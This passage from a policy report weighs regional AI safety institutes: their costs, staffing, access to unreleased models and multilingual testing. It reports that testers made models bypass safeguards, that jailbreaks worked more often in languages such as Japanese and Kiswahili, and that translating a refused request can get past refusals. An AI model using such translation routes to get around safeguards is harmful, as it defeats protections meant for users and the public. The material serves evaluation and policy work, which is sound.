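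An institute at the AU would also need much better security than a conference does. In 2020 Reuters reported, citing a memo, that suspected Chinese hackers had stolen camera footage from the AU's headquarters in Addis Ababa. China denies spying on the AU. Developers would want to know how security had changed since then before they let anyone examine an unreleased model there. They might be more comfortable with testing at a university or a separate secure laboratory, even if the AU remained in charge.

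A Latin American institute might do better to postpone the choice between CEPAL and Mercosur. Three or four willing countries could start it under a simple agreement and let others join later. Brazil would be the most useful founder because of its size and its work on AI legislation. It would probably pay the largest share of the costs and have the most influence, which smaller neighbours might resent.

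Changes of government threaten Latin American plans in particular. Levy Daniel warns that a new administration may drop what the last one agreed to, and that the regional declarations include no way to hold countries to their promises. An institute with a multi-year budget would be harder to abandon than a roadmap that ministers revise annually, though a government that dislikes AI regulation might still stop funding it.

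African governments can change just as abruptly, but regional organisations there have often outlasted them. Smart Africa began in 2013 with seven countries. Three of them, Mali, Gabon and Burkina Faso, have since had military coups, but the alliance has still grown to 40 members. The AU is stricter and suspends governments that come to power in coups. If it ran the institute, it would have to decide whether suspended countries could still receive warnings about dangerous models. They probably should, because their people face the same risks whoever is in power.

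Africa's work on AI safety is most vulnerable in its dependence on foreign money. The Cape Town Hub's grant comes from Britain's foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which employs one of the African plan's co-authors. At the launch of the ACTS institute, Laurent Bochereau of the EU's delegation to the AU mentioned €500.5 million in European research funding across 24 areas, including AI. The Africa AI Council's secretariat relies partly on the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. This help may be well meant, and without it there might be little African work on AI safety. But many of the same African experts say that the continent needs to rely less on foreigners.

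Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, raised a similar concern in February 2026 at a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). He said one outcome to avoid was AI systems that make Africa dependent instead of building its capacity. Safety institutes could create the same dependence. If a donor pays all the salaries, its priorities will influence what the institute studies, and a change of government in London or Ottawa could close it. British and Canadian money at least creates less of a conflict of interest than American or Chinese money would, since most frontier developers are in the United States and China.

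Even if African governments can't yet fund a whole institute, they could reduce this risk by paying the core staff themselves and using grants for equipment and particular projects. If a donor left, the institute would shrink but survive. Having several donors is also safer than having one, provided that none can veto a publication.

Latin America is dependent mostly in other ways. Its public institutions rely heavily on cloud companies from outside the region, according to research that Ebner and colleagues review, and its legislators have borrowed much of their approach from Europe. Levy Daniel doesn't say who would pay for a regional institute. Several middle-income countries in the region could afford a small one, so reaching agreement may be harder than finding the money. In the general survey, too, respondents named a lack of political priority as the main gap more often than a lack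 of funds, and donors can't easily change political priorities.

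## Sharing the cost of staff and computing power

The main financial argument for a regional institute is that a safety test takes the same work to build whether one government uses the results or ten. To test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, for example, specialists have to design realistic tasks, write the software that runs and scores them, compare the scores with what human experts can do, and start again when the tasks become too easy for new models. Once the test exists, sharing the results with another government costs almost nothing.

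The institute needs a minimum number of staff because an expert on pathogens can't usually judge a hacking tool, and each expert needs at least one colleague who can check their work. A national unit of five people would leave whole subjects uncovered. The institute also needs computers that can hold a model without exposing it to theft or letting it reach the internet, and securing them costs about the same for one member country as for ten.

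Computing power is only partly a fixed cost. When testers use a model through the developer's service, the developer's machines do most of the computing. Testers need their own machines when they hold the model's weights. The cost of those machines grows with the number of models and tests, but not with the number of members, unless members use the machines for their own projects.

CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) applies the same argument to the network, whose members could save time and money by dividing up research that they would otherwise duplicate. It also warns that collaboration takes staff time and possibly money. The few officials who understand AI safety already have to attend meetings of the G7, the OECD, the United Nations and the international standards bodies, and a regional institute would add to their workload.

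### What existing institutes spend

The usual comparison is Britain's AI Security Institute, which gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. Britain's technology department, DSIT (2025), budgeted that sum only for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to maintain current operations. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then announced an additional £120 million, which was included in that autumn's Budget, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money has to last. If spread over three years, it would raise the institute's budget to about £100 million a year.

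The figures for the American, Canadian and Singaporean institutes are older. The Centre for Future Generations collected them in 2024, before the American institute changed its name and purpose. The German figures are proposals that Pralle and colleagues found in the public debate.

| Institute | Money | What makes it hard to compare |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year planned (DSIT) | Leaves out the later £120 million and the use of public supercomputers |
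| United States | $10 million for 2024/25 (Centre for Future Generations) | One year's money, dependent on Congress |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years (Centre for Future Generations) | An average of C$10 million a year |
| Singapore | S$50 million in 2022 (Centre for Future Generations) | Set-up grant for a research centre that became the institute later |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million at launch (Centre for Future Generations) | Set-up money for the whole Office, including regulation and the promotion of AI |
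| Germany | €60 million to at least €75 million a year (Pralle and colleagues) | Proposals, not a government budget |

The British institute's £66 million budget does not include its priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which it lists separately. Neighbouring states without supercomputers would have to rent or build this capacity, so copying the institute would probably cost them more than £66 million.

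It is hard to tell from Germany's budget how much the government spends on AI. According to the netzpolitik.org article *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, only three of more than 80 items in the digital ministry's part of the 2027 core budget clearly concern AI.

Staff numbers are a little easier to compare. The British institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It now has more than 100 technical staff. The AI Office has more than 140 people, but its AI Safety unit, with about 40, is the fairer comparison, since many of the office's other staff enforce rules or promote AI.

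Dividing £66 million by 250 people gives £264,000 per person, or about €300,000 at the exchange rates that Transformer used. That amount pays for research grants, equipment and offices as well as salaries. As a rough guide, €60 million would support about 200 people at that rate, and €8 million about 27.

### A worked example

Suppose that ten neighbouring states want an institute with an annual fixed cost F of €60 million, the lower of the German proposals. Each state also has a coordination cost c, which covers the officials who deal with the institute, their travel and a secure connection. If n states pay equal shares, each of them pays:

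F/n + c

With n = 10 and an assumed c of €0.5 million, each state would pay 60/10 + 0.5, or €6.5 million a year. If each state ran its own institute of the same size, it would pay €60 million a year.

Few small states would build an institute that large, however. They are more likely to compare the regional institute with a small national unit costing S. Joining costs the same as the national unit when F/n + c = S, so the highest coordination cost worth paying is:

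c = S − F/n

If a national unit costs €8 million a year, which is close to the American institute's budget for 2024/25, and each member's share of a regional institute is €6 million, joining saves money only if coordination costs each member less than €2 million. A country that could run its own unit for €6 million or less would save nothing by joining, even if coordination cost nothing. This would apply to a country content with an institute on the scale of Canada's, which costs C$10 million a year, or roughly €6 million.

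For €6.5 million, each member would receive the findings of an institute with about 200 people, whereas €8 million would pay for a national unit of about 27. But each member would give up control over what is tested, because its government would be only one of ten making that decision.

Equal shares are hard on poor countries, so most groups of states would consider sharing the cost in proportion to GDP. The following example uses invented GDP shares and keeps F, c and S the same.

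| Member's share of regional GDP | Contribution to F | Total with c = €0.5 million | c above which the €8 million unit is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (one country) | €24 million | €24.5 million | Always cheaper |
| 20% (one country) | €12 million | €12.5 million | Always cheaper |
| 7% (four countries) | €4.2 million | €4.7 million | €3.8 million |
| 3% (four countries) | €1.8 million | €2.3 million | €6.2 million |

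The eight smaller countries now have a bargain, but the largest pays three times what a small unit of its own would cost. Joining saves it €35.5 million a year if it would otherwise build a €60 million institute, but loses it €16.5 million if an €8 million unit would meet its needs. Brazil might face this choice in South America. A compromise would split half the cost equally and half by GDP, so that the largest country paid €15 million and the smallest €3.9 million, before coordination costs.

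Coordination is also a greater burden for small countries. If it costs each country €0.5 million, it adds 2% to the largest country's contribution but 28% to that of each of the smallest. Whatever the financial cost, a ministry with two people working on AI would find it hard to spare one for meetings.

Adding members can eventually raise what each country pays. Each new member reduces the others' share of F by less than the one before, and it may also make agreement harder. Suppose that c rises by an amount k, set here at €150,000, for every member. Under equal shares, each country then pays F/n + kn. This payment is lowest when n is the square root of F/k, which here is the square root of 400, or 20 members, each paying €6 million. With 55 members, as in the African Union, each would pay about €9.3 million, more than the small national unit costs. The value of k is a guess. A strong secretariat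 could keep it low by dealing with each government separately, but it might well be higher in an institute that needs every member's consent for every decision.

### Free riding, the host city and the loss of experts

The formula assumes that all ten states pay. A state that stays out can still read whatever the institute publishes. Much of the world already reads the British institute's reports and uses its testing software for free. If two states leave, the other eight each pay €8 million (60/8 + 0.5), the same as a national unit would cost them. If a third leaves, each remaining state's share rises to about €9.1 million, which gives all seven a financial reason to leave too.

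An institute can discourage this by offering members something that outsiders don't get, such as a say in which models it tests, training for their officials or an early look at results. It should still share serious warnings with non-members, because a cyberattack or a pathogen that starts in their territory can easily reach the members. Multi-year commitments with a long notice period would give the institute time to adjust when a member leaves.

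The host country also gets the jobs, most of the staff's spending and informal contact with the experts, and its share of the bill doesn't reflect these benefits. Germany's search for a site suggests that ten governments might compete hard for them. Besides Berlin, Saarbrücken and Munich, individual members of parliament proposed Dresden and Darmstadt, and there was a case for Bonn because the cybersecurity agency has its headquarters there. Pralle and colleagues consider supporting a struggling region a legitimate aim, but a separate one from finding the place where the institute can work best.

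A site that satisfies governments may deter applicants. Siddhi Pal of the European think tank Interface told Transformer that sought-after European AI experts often move to the United States for higher pay or choose cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam over Brussels. A regional institute in a small capital that no government objects to might have to pay more to attract these experts.

A regional institute would also draw staff from its member countries. If it hired 200 specialists, 20 from each of ten members, a country with 2,000 such people would lose 1% of them, but one with 30 would lose two-thirds. Strict national quotas would therefore do the most damage to the smallest countries, even though they look fair. Hiring without regard to nationality would take fewer people from those countries, but might leave them with nobody inside the institute who knows their circumstances.

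A common salary makes the loss of specialists to the regional institute worse for poorer members, because a salary that is ordinary in the richest member may be several times what the poorest pays. The institute could let some staff work from their home countries. But anyone who handled confidential models would need a secure office there, so members would have to pay again for some of the facilities they meant to share.

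### The AI Office's search for technical leaders

The EU is the best test of whether a regional body can hire these people. When the AI Office opened in mid-2024, it had filled all its senior posts except chief scientific adviser and head of the AI Safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Those two posts mattered most for testing models. The adviser was to focus on testing and evaluating general-purpose models and work closely with the safety unit, according to the job advertisement quoted by Euronews (2025).

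Both searches took far longer than planned. The Commission expected to announce the appointments in summer 2024 at the earliest, but Matthieu Delescluse became head of the safety unit only in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for the adviser's job closed in December 2024, but the post was filled only around August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. It went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to check the behaviour of autonomous systems. He will support the scientific assessment of general-purpose models, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

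Pay was one reason for the delay. In autumn 2025 the Office advertised salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said these would be good salaries in almost any other field in any member state. Leading AI companies, however, pay many of their technical staff more than a million dollars a year. The application process also took several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

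These problems could affect any government office with rigid pay scales and slow procedures. Two others had more to do with the Office being regional. Its staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance nationalities across all 27 member states. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, doubted that this balance was a formal requirement, but it still slowed recruitment and reduced the choice of candidates. The British institute can hire people of almost any nationality for many of its technical jobs. The founders of a new regional institute could allow the same, with security checks for the most sensitive work.

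The Office attracted some strong researchers, including Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. But at least two of its employees left for the British institute in 2025, so the two bodies are competing for the same small group of researchers.

The leadership problem is now largely solved, since both posts have permanent holders, but the Office still has too few staff. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. Pisonero Hernández reported just over 140 the following year. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. The Commission's scientific panel gives the Office access to people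 it might not have been able to hire, but its members serve two-year terms as advisers and can't replace a permanent team that builds and runs tests every week.

### Paying specialists more than other officials

Britain solved part of the pay problem without creating a separate organisation, by letting its institute offer higher salaries than the rest of the civil service. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said its founders deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Its senior recruits include Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

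An ordinary federal office in Germany would find this harder. Federally funded bodies generally may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees, under a rule called the *Besserstellungsverbot*. The state-owned company that Pralle and colleagues propose could pay more if it had the same freedoms as SPRIND, the agency for disruptive innovation. By law, SPRIND may decide for itself to exceed the pay limit if it has compelling reasons. It may also carry 30% of its annual federal funding into later years. With the same freedom, an institute that receives €60 million a year could hold back €18 million for a model that nobody expected when parliament passed the budget.

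The British approach is quicker because it needs no new organisation, but the institute depends on ministers continuing to accept the exception. A German law granting these freedoms would take longer to pass but would be harder to undo.

A regional institute would have to settle pay in its founding agreement. No single country's pay rules need apply, so the members could agree to let specialists earn more than other officials. But poorer members might resent paying foreign engineers several times what their own ministers earn, and a compromise salary could be too low to attract anyone suitable.

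Pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45% since 2023, according to an industry report by the payroll company Rise, cited by Pralle and colleagues. Even a public institute that pays generously would struggle to match the top companies. If it offered their million-dollar packages, about 70 people would use up a €60 million budget, leaving nothing for offices or computers. Public institutes therefore have to attract staff partly through interesting work, early access to models and a sense of public duty, as the British one does.

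### Which costs fall

Pooling resources lowers each country's cost of designing tests, securing a laboratory and employing experts in rare subjects. It can also reduce waste in computing, because a small national unit would need powerful machines for a few weeks around a major release and might leave them idle for much of the year. Ten member countries could share those machines and run each standard test only once on any model available to all of them.

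Hiring experts jointly does little to reduce their salaries. Ten governments that hire together no longer bid against one another, which may help a little, but salaries still depend mostly on what companies and institutes elsewhere pay. An hour of computing for a test also costs about as much in a regional laboratory as in a national one, although a larger customer may get a discount.

Each member must also keep paying the officials at home who act on the institute's warnings. The calculation excludes their salaries because a state needs these officials whether or not it joins. A finance ministry might want to cut their jobs to pay the contribution. For a country in the 3% group, three such officials at an assumed €100,000 each would cost €0.3 million a year, on top of the €2.3 million it pays for the institute and coordination.

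## Access to unreleased models and confidential findings

Developers decide who sees an unreleased model, so even a regional institute with money and good staff may have nothing to test before a release. Supporters hope that developers will give access to a bloc more readily than to one small country. The best evidence comes from 2026, when the EU spent months trying to get access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model that finds and exploits software flaws.

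### What a voluntary agreement contains

An institute and a developer usually begin with a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what each intends to do. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. The memorandums covered access to new models before and after release, and the institute was to advise the companies on making the models safer.

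How much testers can learn depends on the terms of their access. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, listed its terms when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It used the model over an online connection, both in its final form and in a "railfree" version, presumably one without safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up the tests and answered a questionnaire about risks. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its text before publication.

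Developers gain an outside check on their own judgement, which OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes as protection against "self-confirmation". Governments can also add knowledge that a company lacks. In November 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The model completed 90% of non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of apprentice-level ones. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic said such tests were especially useful for understanding effects on national security. The joint test is a modest precedent for a regional laboratory because one developer gave two governments access at once, though these two already trusted each other with secrets.

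When access is compulsory, the regulator chooses the model and the depth of access, and the company can't withdraw if it dislikes the results. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission this power, but lawyers dispute how far it applies before a model is released. A voluntary agreement can cover a model that is still in training. The company's engineers are also more likely to tell testers where to look under a voluntary agreement, because they have little reason to help an investigator who may fine their company.

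### How the EU got Mythos

Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and limited access to about 40 members of a programme called Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple and Google, which could use the model only for defence. The British AI Security Institute was the only member outside the United States, so no EU body was included, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026).

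OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model while the EU was still waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and staff of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the EU would make sure it received access to Mythos if needed.

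Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing after a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA first needed a secure way to use the model, Mythos. The two sides also had to settle how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used it, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The EU had reason to be careful because Anthropic reportedly sends engineers to help the US government deploy models, including for offensive operations, according to The Decoder.

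The White House then restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable, another powerful Anthropic model. It later eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions were still unsure what access they would have. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a newer version that Anthropic had released to selected partners three months earlier. ENISA did not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1. The British institute did not get it either, according to an unnamed source in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

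ENISA was soon testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as well. Access is of little use to a body that can't keep up with it. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that ENISA is not a large organisation, and that producing findings regulators can use from two such models is a substantial task.

CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained in June that the EU was "queuing" to see a threat to its own infrastructure, and that Washington could end its access overnight. CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to test models' hacking abilities itself. Better testers would help the Office evaluate the models it can access, but they couldn't test one that the developer or the White House withheld. Experts consulted by the AI Office considered older or weaker models an imperfect substitute, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert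 findings*.

### Does a region bargain better than a single state?

Britain, acting alone, had access to Mythos in April. The EU, acting for 27 countries, had access to a version of it by September. Germany, the largest of those countries, had still run no tests of its own in late October. Size alone doesn't explain this order, since Britain has fewer people than either Germany or the EU.

A large market gives a region leverage only if the developer fears losing it. The EU's market is far larger than Britain's, yet Anthropic gave Britain access to Mythos first. EU officials don't seem to have threatened Anthropic's sales of other products, and it had few Mythos sales to lose because it wasn't selling the model to the general public. OpenAI faced the same market and law but cooperated earlier, which suggests that a developer's own strategy also matters a good deal.

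The EU's legal powers may have helped it get access to Mythos 5. According to Pisonero Hernández, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August. ENISA got Mythos 5 within six weeks of that date. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before those powers took effect, and the White House's restrictions account for some of the delay that followed. The approaching deadline probably made Anthropic more willing to negotiate, though outsiders can't tell how much, and it did not get the EU access to Mythos 5.1.

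Technical skill better explains Britain's early access. In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm calls the British institute the best-performing of its kind. Skilled testers can tell a developer things it doesn't know about its own model, so giving them access is partly in the developer's interest.

Britain also had the American government's trust. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, the partnership between the two countries' institutes is built on Britain's membership of Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Such trust matters more as models become useful as weapons, because the developer's government then wants a say in who sees them. Since Britain had both skill and trust, we can't tell from the episode which counted for more, and the two together weren't enough to get it access to Mythos 5.1.

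Pooling can give countries more market leverage and expertise, but it doesn't give developers more reason to trust them. Ten governments that act together can offer access to a larger market, and their small groups of specialists can become one strong team. But a secret that ten governments share is only as safe as it is with the least careful of them. A bloc may therefore offer a developer more customers but worse security than its best member could offer alone.

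ASEAN has hundreds of millions of potential customers, but it can't make rules for companies on behalf of its members, so a developer has little reason to fear exclusion from the whole region. Most of the region's testing expertise is in Singapore. The Philippines and Thailand are treaty allies of the United States, while Cambodia and Laos are close to China. The US government might let Singapore's institute test a restricted American model, but it would be much less likely to let a shared ASEAN laboratory do so. Singapore probably has more leverage to get access to the most dangerous models by itself than through ASEAN.

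The African Union would start with less leverage than the EU. It represents more countries, but they spend little on frontier models, and it has neither a testing team nor a law that binds developers. Reports of spying at its headquarters would also count against it. Its best chance of getting access may be to offer developers something they lack, such as testers who know how AI products fail in African clinics.

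Both organisations could make more use of their members' buying power. If several governments put the same clause in their contracts, requiring a supplier to let a regional institute test each major update, a company would have to agree or lose the business. This wouldn't require a treaty. The clause would work best for products that ministries already buy, and would give little access to experimental models that the company doesn't plan to sell.

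### Developers' fear that testers will inform regulators

A developer that cooperates voluntarily risks its disclosures reaching someone who can punish it. This risk is easy to see in Germany, because DE-AISI borrows staff from BNetzA, the country's main enforcer of the AI Act.

If a developer lets DE-AISI test an unreleased model and the testers find weak safeguards, BNetzA can't act against the developer under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, because those powers belong to the Commission. But it can ask the Commission to use them where this is necessary and proportionate to help BNetzA supervise the market. The Commission could then demand documents or test the model itself, and the developer's voluntary cooperation with German scientists would have led to a legal case. Pralle and colleagues describe this as something developers may fear, not as something that has happened.

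Under one proposal, DE-AISI would share only general findings with BNetzA and the cybersecurity agency BSI, without naming developers or passing on confidential details. For example, it could report that several current models help unskilled attackers write ransomware, but not which ones. Developers may not be reassured by the institute's lack of regulatory powers as long as its testers are employees of the two agencies, because those employees will still remember the test results when they return to their regular work. Separate staff, offices and computers would be more convincing, as would a mandate that the government can't quietly extend later.

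The separation would slow enforcement, because BNetzA would know that a problem exists but not which provider's model has it. BNetzA or the Commission would have to question every likely provider, or repeat tests that another part of the state has already done, while people kept using the faulty model. The worst case is a developer that receives the finding and does nothing, because DE-AISI would then hold evidence that the regulator needs but have no right to hand it over.

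An agreement could allow for such cases in advance. It might let the institute name a developer that hasn't fixed a serious danger by a set date, or let the regulator use the finding to order a repair but not to impose a fine. Either exception would make some companies more guarded. A narrow one still seems worthwhile, because a government is unlikely to keep funding testers who must stay silent about a danger that the developer refuses to remove.

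A regional laboratory's findings would go to every member, each with its own regulators, police and disclosure laws. An ASEAN laboratory would therefore need eleven barriers between testers and enforcers, compared with one in Germany, although its lack of legal powers might make it look safer to developers than BNetzA. Even the EU's choice of ENISA for Mythos only partly separates testing from enforcement. ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, but Pisonero Hernández notes that it supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission appears to have said publicly whether ENISA may pass on its findings.

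### Classified findings

Some test results are secret to protect a state's security rather than a company's business. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may draw on classified knowledge of how such weapons work. A test against a power grid may expose the grid's weak points. Governments usually share such material only if the recipient agrees not to pass it on without permission, and they prefer partners who have secrets to offer in return.

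They also keep the circle small because the risk of a leak grows with each member. Suppose that each government has a 2% chance of leaking a given secret in a year, a figure invented for illustration, and that the chances are independent. With n governments, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.98^n

For ten governments this is about 18%, and for the African Union's 55 members about 67%. Careful vetting would lower the figure for each country, but the members would first have to agree on common rules for clearing staff and storing documents, and trust one another to apply them.

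A regional body can do useful work without access to the confidential material itself. Warnings are the easiest thing to share, because recipients mainly need to know what to repair. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that Anthropic eventually allowed Project Glasswing's members to share their findings with outside security teams, regulators and the media. It also reports that Mythos found more than 10,000 critical software flaws in one month. An electricity company in Laos can install the repair for one of those flaws without access to Mythos. The timing of warnings matters, because one sent before a repair exists also helps attackers.

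An institute can also share its test methods, for example by explaining how it builds and scores a test of hacking ability, while keeping the actual tasks confidential. A regional laboratory would then have to write its own tasks, which is slow but gives its staff good practice.

Summaries are the least satisfactory substitute for direct access. A ministry might learn from one that a new model helps trained biologists more than its predecessor did but helps beginners little. The ministry can use this to set priorities but can't check it, and the country that wrote the summary may have left out findings that embarrass one of its own companies.

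Some members could form a smaller group with security clearance inside the regional body. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Hungary has proposed something similar for the EU: a team of independent evaluators who have passed security checks in advance. The group could see classified results and tell the other members what to do about them. Members outside the group would resent paying for findings they can't read, so it would be fair to charge them less.

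### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the leading developers began promising outside evaluators much deeper access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to "embedding" independent evaluators, who would work inside it with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside evaluation.

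More than 100 researchers and other specialists responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to control what they publish and to disclose the terms of their access. They say developers shouldn't own or govern the evaluating organisations, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. They also want each company to admit several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public.

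Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers and office space, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with the redactions. Other evaluators have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

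OpenAI's version is more restrictive. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they can see some of the material that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code and training data. But Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to withhold information for security or commercial reasons and to choose which employees Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI, but the less hostile *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also finds that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, though it praises the choice of assessors.

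None of the evaluators the two companies have named is a public institute or a regional body. Anthropic compares its scheme to placing permanent inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison makes the scheme look better than it is, because bank inspectors work for a regulator that the bank did not choose, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR there.

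Hungary has proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would join developers during development and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a dangerous model. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, argued on 1 December that companies' voluntary promises were not enough and that European countries would achieve more together than separately, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026).

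The power to stop a model would make the team worth having, but it is also the power that developers and the US government are least likely to accept. Most of the laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials can't enter a company's offices without its consent. The EU could threaten to keep the finished model off its market, but that is a slow and costly way to influence work still in progress. A team that only observed and reported would be more likely to get access.

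Regions with less leverage could ask for a narrow assignment like SecureBio's. An institute in Nairobi or Kuala Lumpur might review one chapter of a risk report or one set of safeguards, on a subject it knows better than METR. The open letter's call for a range of expertise supports such a request. The institute would have to accept, at least at first, that the company could block publication, and it should tell its member governments about this restriction.

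Even full access would leave some of the most important choices with the companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible without dictating them. A regional body could publish one and ask every developer active in its market to fill it in. The body would need no confidential information or clearance to do this, and any refusals would at least be public.

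## Testing models in regional languages and for regional harms

A regional institute can test models already on the market in Malay or Kiswahili without early access or a security clearance. Developers tune their safeguards mainly in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. Some harms are also hard to recognize without local knowledge.

Scam centres in Southeast Asia show why local knowledge matters. Criminal groups run them in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, and a UN report estimates that hundreds of thousands of people work in them. Ee and Kraprayoon cite this estimate in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia’s expertise and engagement* (2025) and argue that tests of AI's usefulness to criminals should take account of how these groups operate and what limits them.

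Weak safeguards in one language are a problem everywhere, because someone in Berlin who is refused in English can use software to translate the request into Kiswahili and try again.

### How a multilingual test works

The international network has published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot, in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, shows the method most clearly. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore and eight partners tested the models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages.

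The testers first chose five kinds of harm: violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of privacy, breaches of copyright and other intellectual property, and jailbreaking. Jailbreaking here meant tricking a model into ignoring its instructions, for example to make it reveal a password. For each harm, they wrote a rule defining an acceptable answer.

They then translated about 700 English prompts from public test sets into nine other languages, though some languages got only part of the set. Machines did much of the translation and native speakers corrected it, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. A correct translation can still change the test. One English prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds much more innocent.

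Singapore ran the prompts through both models. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

A third model, known as a judge, scored every answer on whether it was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People who spoke the language did the same. The two questions are separate because a model can give a safe answer without refusing.

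Finally, the testers compared the two sets of scores. Where the scores differed, the human scorers explained why, and their verdict took precedence over the judge's. But the scorers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them. In the next exercise, Singapore put the judge's verdicts on a separate sheet.

### What the joint exercises found

On average, people rated 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. On privacy, results in English were worse than in some other languages. The difference between languages was largest for jailbreaking, where at least one model did particularly badly in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

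The table gives the six languages in which the judge and the human scorers disagreed most, with one result from each country's own analysis.

| Language and scoring country | Judge and people disagreed | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese (Japan) | 18.9% | Jailbreaks of one model worked 63.7% of the time, against 26.3% in English |
| Telugu (Canada) | 15.0% | One model answered more than 75% of prompts in English |
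| Mandarin (Australia) | 10.6% | Three kinds of jailbreak worked more than half the time |
| Farsi (Canada) | 8.9% | In 21 cases the English answer was acceptable but the Farsi one was not |
| French (France) | 8.3% | Both models resisted jailbreaks better in English, by 8 to 10 percentage points |
| Korean (South Korea) | 6.7% | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean, and 29 only in English |

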